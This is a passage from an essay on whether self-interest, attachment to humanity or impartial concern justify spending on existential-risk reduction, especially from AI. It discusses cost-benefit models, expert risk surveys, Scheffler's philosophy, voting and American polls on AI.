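The first dollar buys the most safety, so if it is not worth spending, no later dollar is either. Jones tests this approximately by multiplying the share of the avoidable risk that a year's GDP would remove, the number of years of spending, and the value of avoiding that risk, measured in years of GDP. If the product is below 1, the best amount to spend is zero. At baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. It would be 0.6 if spending were one-fifth as effective, and 0.3 if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

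The 10 in this test appears to be a mistake. Ten years of spending buy more safety than one year, but the test leaves out that they also cost ten times as much. In Jones's baseline, spending a year's GDP lowers each person's risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but the spending costs about $85,000 per person. Without the 10, the product is 0.3, and the best amount to spend is zero.

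The full model has the same problem. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, but removing the entire 1% risk would be worth only $100,000. If costs and benefits are both measured over the decade, optimal spending in the baseline case falls to zero, and spending is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 2.4%. At a risk of 10%, optimal spending returns to 15.8% of GDP because the tenfold higher risk offsets the omitted cost.

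The simple formula holds up better. Its 1.8% is a share of one year's GDP, so spread over a decade it comes to 0.18% a year, or about $50 billion a year for the United States. That is close to the $40 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley propose. In slides for an August 2025 talk, Jones ended with the fairly modest figure of a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, which he called straightforward to justify. So self-interest supports spending far more than governments do now, but it supports spending a tenth of national income only if the danger is much greater than 1%.

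### One decision-maker, and safety that money can buy

Both calculations treat a country as one person deciding how to spend her own money. In Jones's model, the risk depends on total spending and everyone spends the same amount, so when the person in the model spends more, everyone does. His result therefore supports a levy like the one described earlier, but not a gift to the voluntary fund.

Shulman and Thornley treat the US government as the decision-maker, which is more realistic because governments can tax. But other countries also benefit from American spending and may leave the United States to pay. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, a programme that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points is too expensive for the United States alone, but it would be worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the bill.

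The other assumption is that spending money reduces the risk, and nobody has measured by how much. To defend their figure of 0.1 points, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that differ only in ways we are uncertain about. They claim their programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in 1,000. They call this a low bar, and for pandemics it seems to be one, because vaccines and protective equipment are known to work. In his random runs, Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove anywhere from none to 99% of the avoidable risk, a range so wide that it suggests the effect is largely unknown.

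For AI, it is less clear which precautions to pay for. Shulman and Thornley would fund research into making powerful systems do what people intend, but they also warn that rival companies and countries may cut corners in a race. More research will not stop such a race. Jones asks how to make AI companies bear the cost of the risk they impose on others, and suggests a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research. If the best precaution is to slow down, any benefits of AI would also be delayed. Jones leaves that loss out of his calculation because he takes the development of AI for granted.

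### How near and how large is the danger?

Ord published his estimates in 2020, and AI has advanced quickly since then. Shulman and Thornley also acknowledge that spreading the risk evenly over ten decades, as they do, may overstate this decade's share, since the most dangerous period for AI may be more than ten years away. They add that people will probably be better prepared by then, which partly offsets the overstatement.

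The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters. In May and June 2026, it asked them how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that, within five years of starting, kills more than 10% of the world's population. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for a slow scenario, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which by then it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

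| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

AI researchers give higher figures in a survey that the research group AI Impacts has repeated since 2016. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, describes the latest results, published in September 2026 from answers given in December 2024. The median researcher saw a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, up from 5% a year earlier. The average was 18.3%.

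These figures are weaker evidence about present people's chance of dying than they seem. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that different people get different versions of the question. One version covers the next hundred years, while others give no date. A person could also survive a loss of human power, so her risk of dying may be lower than the total. Only 10% of the invited researchers replied, and the survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies.

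Some people in those companies expect much worse, much sooner. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on making AI systems share human values, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10% (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton said a 10% chance within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026).

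*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave no number, but *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

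Researchers who speak out in public may be more worried than their colleagues, so their figures cannot be taken to represent the whole field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys, in turn, may attract people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve, and that small changes in their wording can produce very different answers.

The disagreement matters much more for large spending than for small. If Hubinger and Hinton are right, a self-interested country should spend on the scale that Jones recommends. The panel's estimate of 5% by 2050 is about 2% per decade, which is slightly too low to justify any spending in Jones's corrected baseline, and the risk under slow progress is far too low. But $10 billion for AI safety would be worth spending if it reduced the risk of catastrophe by about one chance in 50,000. Even the slow-progress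 risk of 0.08% by 2030 is about forty times that, although the argument for spending would be weaker if the catastrophe killed only a tenth of humanity.

### When the danger lies beyond present lifetimes

The argument from self-interest also weakens quickly as the danger gets further off. Suppose everyone lives to eighty and ages are spread evenly. If a catastrophe would strike in ten years, people alive today would gain 77% of the years of life saved by preventing it. This is close to the 80% that Shulman and Thornley calculate from real population data. The table shows what their 0.1-point cut in risk would be worth to living Americans if the danger came later, again valuing each life at $7 million.

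| Years until the danger | Share of saved years that goes to people now alive | Value at a 3% discount rate | Value at a 7% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77% | $724 billion | $494 billion |
| 30 | 39% | $204 billion | $65 billion |
| 50 | 14% | $41 billion | $6 billion |
| 70 | 2% | $2.5 billion | $0.2 billion |

The $400 billion programme passes if the danger is ten years away but fails if it is thirty years away. On the more generous assumptions and with a 3% discount rate, it would still pass at thirty years but fall slightly short at fifty. A self-interested generation that expected the danger in fifty years could also wait and leave most of the spending to people who would be at greater risk.

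Expert forecasts of timing fall on both sides of this line. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, according to Portfolio. In 2016, their answer was 2061. But when asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave a date of 2098. It is not clear why two such similar questions got answers 56 years apart. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect much faster progress. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites their November 2026 update, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better AI systems.

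These dates are not forecasts of catastrophe, but the danger is unlikely to come long before AI is highly capable. The forty-year-old woman with two small children would be 56 in 2042, with perhaps thirty years of life left. By 2098 she would almost certainly be dead, and a child of hers who is five now would be 77. Even her love for her children would then give her little reason to pay today for protection against a danger that far off.

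## Caring about humanity's future out of attachment

The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks that someone like the woman with two small children may still have strong reasons to care about a catastrophe after her death, even if she is not impartial. These reasons come from her attachment to things that will outlast her, including humanity itself.

This kind of attachment is a form of partiality toward humanity as a whole. It extends to people who are not yet born, but it does not require a person to give weight to every possible happy life. Someone can want humanity to continue, as she might want her family or her language to continue, without wanting it to be as large as possible.

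### Two imagined endings

In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asks readers to suppose that they will live a normal life span, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. By "afterlife" he means only that other people go on living after one's own death. Scheffler thinks few people would be indifferent to the news, though a purely self-interested person would be, since she would never experience the collision. He also thinks few would weigh the joy the asteroid would end against the suffering it would end to decide whether it was bad on balance.

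Scheffler expects people to feel dismay and lose interest in much of what they do. A cancer researcher may keep working even if she doesn't expect anyone to find a cure in her lifetime, but she would have much less reason to continue if there would soon be nobody left to cure. He thinks people would also have less reason to pursue a good deal of political reform, building and scholarship, and that fewer would want children.

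Part of the dismay is horror at the violent deaths of one's friends and family. To set that horror aside, Scheffler borrows the plot of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity has become infertile and the last generation is growing old, but nobody has to die early. James still describes a world of apathy and despair, which Scheffler finds believable. He suspects that even music, books and good food would lose some of their appeal, though he is less sure about these. Relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever, and friendship would probably keep much of its importance.

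Scheffler observes that nobody treats it as a catastrophe that everyone now alive will be dead before very long, but people would treat universal infertility as one, even though it would shorten no one's life. He concludes that, in some respects, the coming into existence of strangers matters more to people than their own survival or that of those they love.

One selfish explanation of the difference is that the last generation would have nobody to feed and nurse it in old age. Scheffler answers that he finds it incredible that people would face the end of humanity calmly, even if robots could look after everyone. He also doubts that they would despair only because they had grown up expecting humanity to go on. He thinks that people who had always known they were the last would lack confidence in their activities from the start.

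Scheffler admits that all of this is guesswork about imaginary situations. He claims to describe his own attitudes and those of anyone who shares them, however many people that may be.

### Four kinds of reason

In a later book, Scheffler (2018), in *Why worry about future generations?*, sorted the reasons for caring about the future into four kinds:

- **Love.** People love humanity and want it to last.
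- **Interest.** They want to lead worthwhile lives, and much of what makes their lives worthwhile depends on there being people later.
- **Valuation.** They value particular things, such as a science or a religion, and valuing something normally includes wanting it to survive.
- **Reciprocity.** Future people depend on the living for the world they will inherit, while the living depend on future people to give their activities a point.

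Greaves explains in a review of the book that Scheffler rejects the broadly utilitarian account mainly because it makes concern for the future look like a moral duty that people fulfil out of sympathy. Scheffler still gives beneficence a role, but a smaller one.

Scheffler's point about reciprocity conflicts with Persson and Savulescu's remark that future people have nothing to offer. On his account, they offer a great deal simply by existing and carrying things on. But they cannot withhold this from a generation that treats them badly, so nobody has to bargain with them, and the exchange restrains only people who already care what happens after they die.

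Attachment can also lead to different choices than impartial concern would. Suppose humans died out and a new species of equally intelligent and happy creatures took their place. Someone who counted only welfare would have no reason to mind the replacement itself. Scheffler thinks the new species might be some consolation, but he doubts that most people would find this outcome just as good as humanity's survival.

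### Humanity's own value, and debts to the dead

*On the survival of humanity* (Frick, 2017) compares two explanations of why humanity should survive. One is that every additional happy life makes the world better. Many people do not believe this. They want people to be happy but have no view on whether there should be more happy people. Frick's alternative is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response to something with such value is to sustain it. Someone who values the Welsh language in this way wants people to go on speaking it, but she need not want as many speakers as possible.

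This gives a new reason to agree with Parfit about his two nuclear wars. The 80 million survivors of the lesser war would keep humanity going, so killing the last 1% would destroy something that killing the first 99% would not. It also gives a reason to build the refuges that Shulman and Thornley could not justify from self-interest. The weakness is that a small humanity would apparently have as much final value as a large one. If final value were all that mattered, a war that killed billions but left humanity able to recover would be little worse than peace, so Frick's reason can only add to ordinary concern for the victims.

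It is also unclear what has to survive. The essay *‘Humanity’* notes that Frick raises this question at the end of his paper without settling it. It argues that few people, when pressed, think humanity is just all the human beings alive. If they also value science, art and institutions, a few thousand survivors who had lost all of these would preserve only part of what they value.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord looks to the past for further reasons to care about humanity's future. He takes up Edmund Burke's idea that society is a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn. People today inherited farming, medicine and science from ancestors they cannot repay, but they can pass the inheritance on. Earlier generations also began projects too large for one lifetime, such as ending war or understanding the universe, and these will fail if humanity ends now. Ord adds that the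 living may have a duty to right some past wrongs, which they can do only if there is time.

Someone can accept these reasons without having a view on the value of unborn people's happiness. But gratitude depends on what people have received, and a person born into extreme poverty might reasonably feel that she doesn't owe much to her ancestors or the rest of humanity.

### Concern for others or for one's own projects?

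In a Boston Review article on the book made from Scheffler's lectures, Mark Johnston sets out an objection by the philosophers Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt. If the end of humanity would drain the meaning from a person's life, she has a self-regarding reason to hope it doesn't happen. Her fear of infertility would then show how much she needs future people, not how much she cares about them.

Scheffler replied that the word "egoism" matters little, because people would still turn out to be deeply vulnerable to the fate of strangers. His lectures already contain a better reply. He imagines that a powerful being offers the people of the infertile world a choice between restoring humanity's future and giving them a drug that makes them falsely believe in it. Either would restore their enthusiasm for life. If they cared only about their own sense of meaning, they would have no reason to prefer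 the real future to the drug. Scheffler assumes they would prefer the real future, and he is surely right about most people.

The drug example shows that people want their projects to actually succeed, but not that they want this for the sake of future people. Whether they do depends on the project. The cancer researcher wants patients to recover, so she cannot care about her project without caring about some of the people it will help. A historian of Bulgaria's wars, another of Scheffler's examples, may only want someone to read his work. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, thinks that Scheffler relies too much on what people contribute to later generations. Critics can answer that helping oneself or one's living friends gives life enough meaning. Metz argues that attachment to humanity is a better basis for Scheffler's conclusion.

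Johnston is more sceptical of the claim that unborn strangers matter more than the people one loves. Nothing would matter to anyone without oxygen, but it would be odd to say that oxygen matters more than one's children. Scheffler had anticipated this objection and answered that humanity's survival, unlike oxygen, also matters to people in its own right. That makes humanity's survival more than a background condition, but it does not show that it matters more than the people one loves. People also know that the parents and friends they love will die, but they do not think of humanity as having a normal life span, which may be why its end seems so much more shocking.

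A fair test of Scheffler's comparison would make people choose between saving those they care about and prolonging humanity. Johnston imagines that he belongs to an infertile tribe that makes up half of humanity and includes everyone he cares about. If the tribe is destroyed now, the other half will continue humanity for about seven more generations. If he saves it, humanity will end sooner. He does not know what he would do, and he expects some people would save the tribe. Scheffler's comparison is therefore unproven, but the case for precautions requires only that people care enough about humanity's survival to give up something for it. Even that much concern would complicate Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery, since a patient may care what happens to others if the operation fails.

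### How many generations?

People do not seem to need humanity to last forever. Scheffler recalls the boy in *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The scene is funny because that day is billions of years away. If the universe were going to break apart shortly after the boy's death, Scheffler thinks the boy might have a point. He suggests that people want humanity to survive for a long and indefinite time after them, but do not know how to think about billions of years.

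Johnston suspects that the self-regarding part of this concern extends only a few generations. Someone who needed successors to give her work a point might accept terrible global warming if it came late enough. He thinks protecting humanity over the long term would still require impersonal benevolence.

One answer is that each generation will have attachments of its own. The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species will come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. People in 2200 will care about 2300, just as people now care about the next century. This answer works for dangers that people can deal with when they arrive, but not for mistakes made now that cannot be undone later, because the people who care most will have no power to prevent the harm.

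Impartial concern reaches further, but Handfield expects that it will eventually favour ending the species, while people's attachments will still give them reason not to. Whether or not he is right, someone who cares about humanity because she loves it will not change her mind about its survival whenever the expected balance of happiness turns negative.

Making the value of present lives depend too heavily on future lives also risks a regress. If a life is worthwhile only when worthwhile lives come after it, then the last generation's lives are not worthwhile, nor are their parents' lives, and so on back to the beginning. Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme, which needs new investors forever. He answers that the joy of food, friendship or music is complete in itself. Scheffler can avoid the regress by claiming only that many activities lose much of their value when the end is near, and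 his exceptions for friendship and relief from pain suggest that this is all he means. But the more people can enjoy without successors, the less reason they have to make sacrifices for future generations.

### Loyalty to a nation

Many people are more attached to a nation or a religion than to humanity. Scheffler observes that some of them care about their group's survival almost as much as about their family's. Since no nation can survive human extinction, a patriot has a reason to want humanity to survive. He will also support vaccines and safer laboratories at home, which protect foreigners too.

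The patriot's loyalty becomes a problem when safety depends on trusting a rival. Suppose a country can race another to build a dangerous weapon, and racing brings a 5% risk of killing everyone. Holding back removes that risk but brings a 10% chance that the rival will conquer the country and destroy its language and institutions. If the patriot cares only about his nation's survival, he should favour the race, because it halves the chance that the nation will disappear. A person attached to humanity as a whole should want her country to hold back. Persson and Savulescu worry about this kind of narrow loyalty, and Scheffler's argument doesn't guarantee that attachment to humanity will be stronger.

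Concern for the distant future need not reduce concern for foreigners, however. *Intergenerational concern relates to constructive coping and emotional reactions to climate change* describes research in which people with strong longtermist beliefs also showed more moral concern for outsiders alive today than other people did. But this is a correlation in an unusual group, whose concern may be closer to impartiality than to love of a nation.

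### How much of this concern people already have

Schubert and colleagues tested a version of the infertility case. They randomly gave 1,251 British participants one of five versions of Parfit's comparison, then repeated the test with 855 Americans. In one version the catastrophe made 80% or 100% of people sterile instead of killing them, and in another the victims were zebras. Samples of 196 Oxford students and 71 people who considered existential risk the most important cause saw only two of the versions. The table gives the share of participants who thought the step from 80% to 100% made the greater difference, counting only those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order.

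| Version | British | American | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People die, no reminder | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| People die, reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| People die, survivors' descendants have a very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

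The sterility result is a problem for Scheffler's view. If humanity's survival mattered to people as much as he believes, most participants should have thought that sterilizing the last 20% made the greater difference, because only then does humanity end. Fewer than half of the British and fewer than a third of the Americans thought so, and the American figure was not reliably higher than the 19% who said the same about deaths. Scheffler could reply that he asks people to imagine living in a dying world, while these participants answered a short question online. The effect of the reminder supports that reply.

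The experiment cannot show which concern the reminder prompted. Half of the British participants may have started to count future happy lives, or they may have thought of human history being cut short. The two are even harder to separate in the version with a very good future, because participants read both that people would be happier if humanity survived and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. The rise from 50% to 77% could be due to either concern.

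Coleman and colleagues did not repeat this comparison, but they asked 185 Americans why extinction would be bad. The reasons respondents endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure to meet a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. The loss of progress is the kind of reason Scheffler and Ord have in mind, so attachment to humanity's achievements does not seem limited to philosophers.

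It is less clear how much people would give up for it. In the same sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority, though other Americans ranked it below healthcare and poverty when they had to choose. Coleman and colleagues then tried to change such choices in an experiment with 1,000 Americans, by asking half of the participants to think first about a risk to a city of one million people. This lowered, from 20% to 9.5%, the median chance of extinction at which people would make preventing it the top priority. But these participants were no more willing than the others to put preventing extinction ahead of healthcare, education and other present needs.

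## Why individuals do little about a danger they share

Shulman and Thornley concede that working for a safer world is in few people's self-interest, even though many would benefit from one. They do not calculate how little each person gains from her own efforts, but this can be calculated from their figures.

### A tax and a gift

Their ten-year programme would cost $400 billion, or about $1,200 for each American if everyone paid the same tax. It would lower each American's risk of dying by about 0.055 percentage points. That reduction is worth about $6,500 per person at the Department of Transportation's main figure of $11.8 million for a statistical life. The earlier estimate of almost $1,600 used more cautious assumptions.

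Suppose instead that Congress does nothing, and one American gives $1,000 to a private fund for the same work. If every dollar lowers the risk equally, she has paid for one 400-millionth of the programme. Her own gain is one 400-millionth of $6,500, or $0.000016. The table shows what her gift is worth to wider groups, with every life valued at $11.8 million wherever the person lives. The last column shows how much weight she would have to put on each other person's good, compared with her own, for the gift to be worth $1,000 to her.

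| Who benefits | Value of a $1,000 gift | Weight needed on each other person |
|---|---|---|
| The giver | $0.000016 | No weight is enough |
| The giver and her two children | $0.00005 | No weight is enough |
| All Americans | $5,350 | 19% |
| Everyone alive | $147,000 | 0.7% |

A weight of 1% means that she would give up $1 to spare a stranger a loss of $100. This small concern is enough here because there are so many strangers. Her love for her family makes almost no difference, since it adds only two people. If she cared only about her compatriots, she would need to care about each of them a fifth as much as she does about herself, which is a lot to ask.

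The tax is a better bargain for her only because 330 million other people pay it too. Her own $1,200 accounts for about two thousandths of a cent of the $6,500 she gains, so self-interest can justify the tax but not the gift. A purely selfish person would be glad to see the tax pass and would then evade it if she could, so the government would have to enforce it.

Many people are neither purely selfish nor willing to give alone. Shulman and Thornley cite the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who say that citizens may be willing to pay for a moral commitment if and only if they know that others are paying too. A tax gives them that assurance. It can also raise a large sum from many people who each care only a little. When the US Department of Justice assessed a rule on access to public buildings, it noted that the benefits would justify the costs even if people who don't use wheelchairs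 were willing to pay only pennies each.

### Is a little concern really enough?

The arithmetic multiplies a small concern for each person by about nine billion people, but Persson and Savulescu observed that sympathy hardly grows with the number of victims. Someone who would readily give up $1 to save a stranger $100 may feel nothing about reducing nine billion strangers' risk of death by a tiny fraction. To act on the arithmetic, she has to trust it more than her sympathy. She needs only a little impartial concern, but it has to be an unusual kind that grows with the number of people affected.

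Second, even if the gift is better than keeping the money, another gift may be better still. On these figures, the gift saves about one life for every $80,000. With the larger cut in risk that Shulman and Thornley think more realistic, the cost falls to $16,000. But charities that distribute malaria nets can save a life for several thousand dollars, according to the charity evaluator GiveWell. A person who cared a little about everyone alive might therefore give the money to malaria nets rather than to reducing existential risk.

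She could return to the catastrophe fund for two reasons. First, some of its projects are probably far better than the average. For example, if the $10 billion for AI safety cut the risk by 0.05 percentage points, it would save a life for every $4,000, though nobody knows whether it would cut the risk that much. Second, she might also count people who have not been born. A small concern for the living is enough to overcome selfishness, but she may need a wider concern, or more confidence about what works, to choose existential risk as her cause.

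The assumption that every dollar lowers the risk equally usually matters little. A real project may achieve nothing until it reaches its funding target, such as the $5 million a laboratory might need to finish a vaccine. But a giver usually does not know how close the total is, and her $1,000 has a small chance of being the gift that completes it, so its average effect is much the same. The effect would differ if she knew that the project could not reach its target, or that it would do so without her, as with the herdsman who is sure that his restraint will not be decisive.

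### Why bother to vote?

Even if a tax is the selfish person's best hope, she has little reason to vote for it, because one vote is almost as ineffective as one gift. Suppose that an American election will decide whether the programme goes ahead, that she would gain $5,300 from it after paying the tax, and that her vote has a one-in-60-million chance of deciding the result. Voting is then worth about a hundredth of a cent to her. If it takes an hour that she values at $30, she is better off not voting.

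Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan argue that voting becomes rational once people care a little about others. Let p be the chance that one vote decides the election, b the average benefit to each person if the better side wins, N the number of other people affected and w the weight the voter gives to each of them. The expected value of her vote is:

p × b + p × N × w × b

The first term, her own gain, shrinks towards nothing as the electorate grows. In an election that could go either way, the second term stays about the same, because p falls roughly in proportion to the number of voters while N rises in the same proportion. In the example, the vote is worth about $29,000 to Americans as a whole, so she has reason to spend the hour if she gives each of them about 0.1% of the weight she gives herself.

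In a town of 3,300 people, if a voter's chance of deciding a local vote with the same stakes is one in 600, her own expected gain rises to about $9, but the expected gain to the whole town is still about $29,000. In both places, a selfish person would stay at home and a slightly public-spirited person would vote.

Voting requires a weight of only 0.1% on each compatriot, compared with 19% for the gift, because an hour of her time can influence how 330 million people's money is spent. Ordinary patriotism is enough to justify voting, even without any concern for foreigners or the unborn. In a state where one party is far ahead and her chance of deciding the election is one in a billion, she would still need a weight of only about 1.7%.

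The argument assumes that she knows which side is better, but self-interest also gives her no reason to spend an evening finding out how dangerous AI or engineered viruses are. If she votes against a programme that would have protected her, she loses a hundredth of a cent on average. She would look into a rumour that her car's brakes were faulty because she could have them repaired, but nothing she learns about a global danger lets her protect herself in that way. Ignorance of a shared danger can therefore result from the collective action problem, as well as being a separate cause of weak precautions.

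The voter also needs a candidate who would enact the programme. Elections combine dozens of issues, and someone who wants safer laboratories may find that both candidates ignore the subject, or may disagree on everything else with the one who addresses it. Someone has to make laboratory safety an election issue before people can vote on it.

### The few who campaign for everyone

Shulman and Thornley do not expect politicians or regulators to do this unprompted. They compare the situation to climate policy in earlier decades, when officials had little to gain by proposing anything. They suggest that people who are willing to make sacrifices for others should spend their time and money on making the danger known. They think longtermists are well suited to this work, which benefits the present generation by giving it protection it would not have organised for itself, and later generations because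 the same measures reduce existential risk.

The campaign need not involve many people. Suppose that 1,000 people each give up a year's work worth $60,000 and together raise the programme's chance of becoming law by one percentage point. Americans together would gain an expected $17.5 billion, almost 300 times what the campaign cost. Each campaigner could expect to gain $53 from the whole campaign and about five cents from her own part in it. These numbers are made up, but if they are anywhere near right, one public-spirited person in 330,000 could be enough.

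Some people campaign against a shared danger for selfish reasons. A lobbyist gets a salary, a scientist may get a grant and a reputation, and a politician may get votes. But somebody has to pay the lobbyist, and the people most willing to pay often oppose safety rules. A company that expects a rule to cost it $1 billion has good reason to spend $10 million fighting it. A citizen who would gain $100 worth of safety from the rule has no selfish reason to spend even $100 defending it, although citizens together may have far more at stake than the company.

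A clearer case of personal sacrifice is the Anthropic researcher who publicly quit his job in September 2026 because he feared that AI was on a path to wipe out humanity. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a report on a Reuters/Ipsos poll, mentions his resignation. He may well have been afraid for his own life, but quitting one job does very little to protect it, so self-interest explains his decision only if he also hoped for fame. His decision makes more sense if he wanted to warn other people.

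Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that relying on a small group of unusually motivated people has a drawback, because the present generation may worry that longtermists with political power would go too far. A policy that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad could require higher taxes, cuts to medical care and pensions, and very strict limits on new technology, all for tiny reductions in risk. Shulman and Thornley therefore want longtermists to commit to supporting only policies that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, plus whatever else citizens are willing to fund for moral reasons, even after the cheap precautions are in place. This depends on longtermists keeping their word when they could achieve more of what they value by breaking it.

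One early sign of progress in Congress came in 2022, when a Senate committee approved a bill that would require the president to set up a committee on global catastrophic risk and send Congress a detailed assessment of the risk. The measure is cheap, and it is easier to get politicians to study a danger than to spend $400 billion on it.

### Do people doubt the danger?

People may take weak precautions because they don't believe in the danger. This is a simpler explanation than the one given so far, that people who believe in a danger and want to be safe from it still have no selfish reason to act. Shulman and Thornley themselves mention "widespread ignorance of the risks" and say that many people find it hard to grasp how likely a global catastrophe is and how large it would be.

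Covid-19 has killed more than 1.2 million Americans, and people learned the danger of pandemics from their own experience. Yet Shulman and Thornley report that funding to prevent future pandemics has hardly increased. A large spending bill under President Biden originally contained $2.7 billion for it, but Congress removed the money before the bill became the Inflation Reduction Act. People may have thought of Covid as a once-in-a-century event, or wanted to forget it. Still, if fear for oneself were enough to produce strong precautions, it should have done so after Covid.

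Americans no longer seem ignorant of the danger from AI. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% said that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. Trump voters and Harris voters did not differ much, although a larger share of those on the left saw a significant risk.

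The share depends on the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. This does not contradict the lower figure, because a person can be concerned about a threat she thinks quite unlikely.

Public First did its interviews just after warnings from current and former Anthropic employees had made headlines and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown. Some of the alarm may fade with the news, but it did not begin that month. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, a 2025 paper that reviews earlier research, describes a comparison in which American voters rated AI's risks to society as both more likely and more serious than AI experts did.

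It is harder to know how deeply people hold these beliefs. If 17% of American adults, about 45 million people, really thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, we would expect some sign of it in how they save, vote and spend their free time. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) includes a photograph of people supporting restrictions at New York's City Hall before an October council hearing on AI safety, with a caption that describes them as a small group.

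Perhaps most of the 45 million did not mean what they said, since it is easy to give a dramatic answer to an online survey. But we would expect a small crowd even if they did, because any benefit from one more protester goes almost entirely to other people. Even someone certain of the danger barely improves her own chance of survival by protesting. Low turnout therefore cannot show that people disbelieve in the danger.

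### Support without pressure

The same polls show broad support for precautions. Reuters/Ipsos polled 1,277 American adults online over the four days ending on 20 September 2026. The Straits Times reports that 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. When they had to choose, 73% said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% said the opposite.

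Support shrinks as the proposal becomes more drastic. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, a very mild measure. In the Public First survey, 48% favoured a pause in AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found that most wanted to slow AI but very few wanted to stop it.

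On this evidence, a lack of concern among voters does not explain why the United States has done so little, since most of them already want it to do more. But none of these questions included what safety would cost, such as the $1,200 per person for Shulman and Thornley's programme. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans to rank society's aims, respondents placed extinction risk behind healthcare and poverty. A politician can reasonably conclude from both results that ignoring AI will lose him few votes.

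Voters may also expect neither party to act differently on AI, in which case public-spirited voting can do little. Fortune reports that in an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% said AI was developing too fast and eight in ten wanted it kept under human control, but they had little confidence in either party to manage it. When the Reuters/Ipsos poll came out, President Trump favoured rapid development and the House of Representatives was in recess until November.

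Trust also matters in Europe. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) analyses how beliefs about AI are related among people asked about the European Union's rules. People who know that the rules exist tend to be interested in AI and to look for information, while support for the rules is more closely related to perceived risk, trust and the credibility of institutions. Someone may therefore believe in a danger and care about it, whether out of fear for herself or concern for strangers, and still oppose a precaution because she doubts that the government will carry it out competently.

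### Do people form political opinions out of self-interest?

People who favour precautions might do so for their own sake or for the sake of others. Political scientists have long studied which of these motives shapes opinion on other subjects, usually by comparing people with different amounts at stake. If self-interest matters, the unemployed should support guaranteed jobs much more than the employed do, and people without health insurance should be keener on national health insurance than those who have it.

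In a 1991 review, the psychologists David Sears and Carolyn Funk concluded that such differences are usually small. The main exceptions are cases where the stakes are large and obvious, such as a property tax that falls on homeowners. Long-standing "symbolic" attitudes, such as party loyalty and ideology, predict opinions much better than self-interest does. *Self-Interest, Symbolic Attitudes, and Support for Public Policy* (2009) extended this work to national election surveys from 1972 to 2004. Symbolic attitudes were still far more important than any of the measures of self-interest in predicting opinions on guaranteed jobs and incomes and on national health insurance.

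This result is less surprising given that one person's opinion will almost certainly not decide whether a policy passes. Someone who supports a policy that harms her therefore loses almost nothing by doing so, and she is free to say what she thinks is right for the country, or what her friends and her party think.

The psychologists Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban dispute the evidence. In ProSocial World's *We like to think people vote against their self interest*, they claim that self-interest is a "major determinant" of political opinions, though not the only one. In *Self-Interest Is Often a Major Determinant of Issue Attitudes* (2017), they point out that this was also the view, at least on social welfare, in *The American Voter*, a classic study of opinion in the 1950s.

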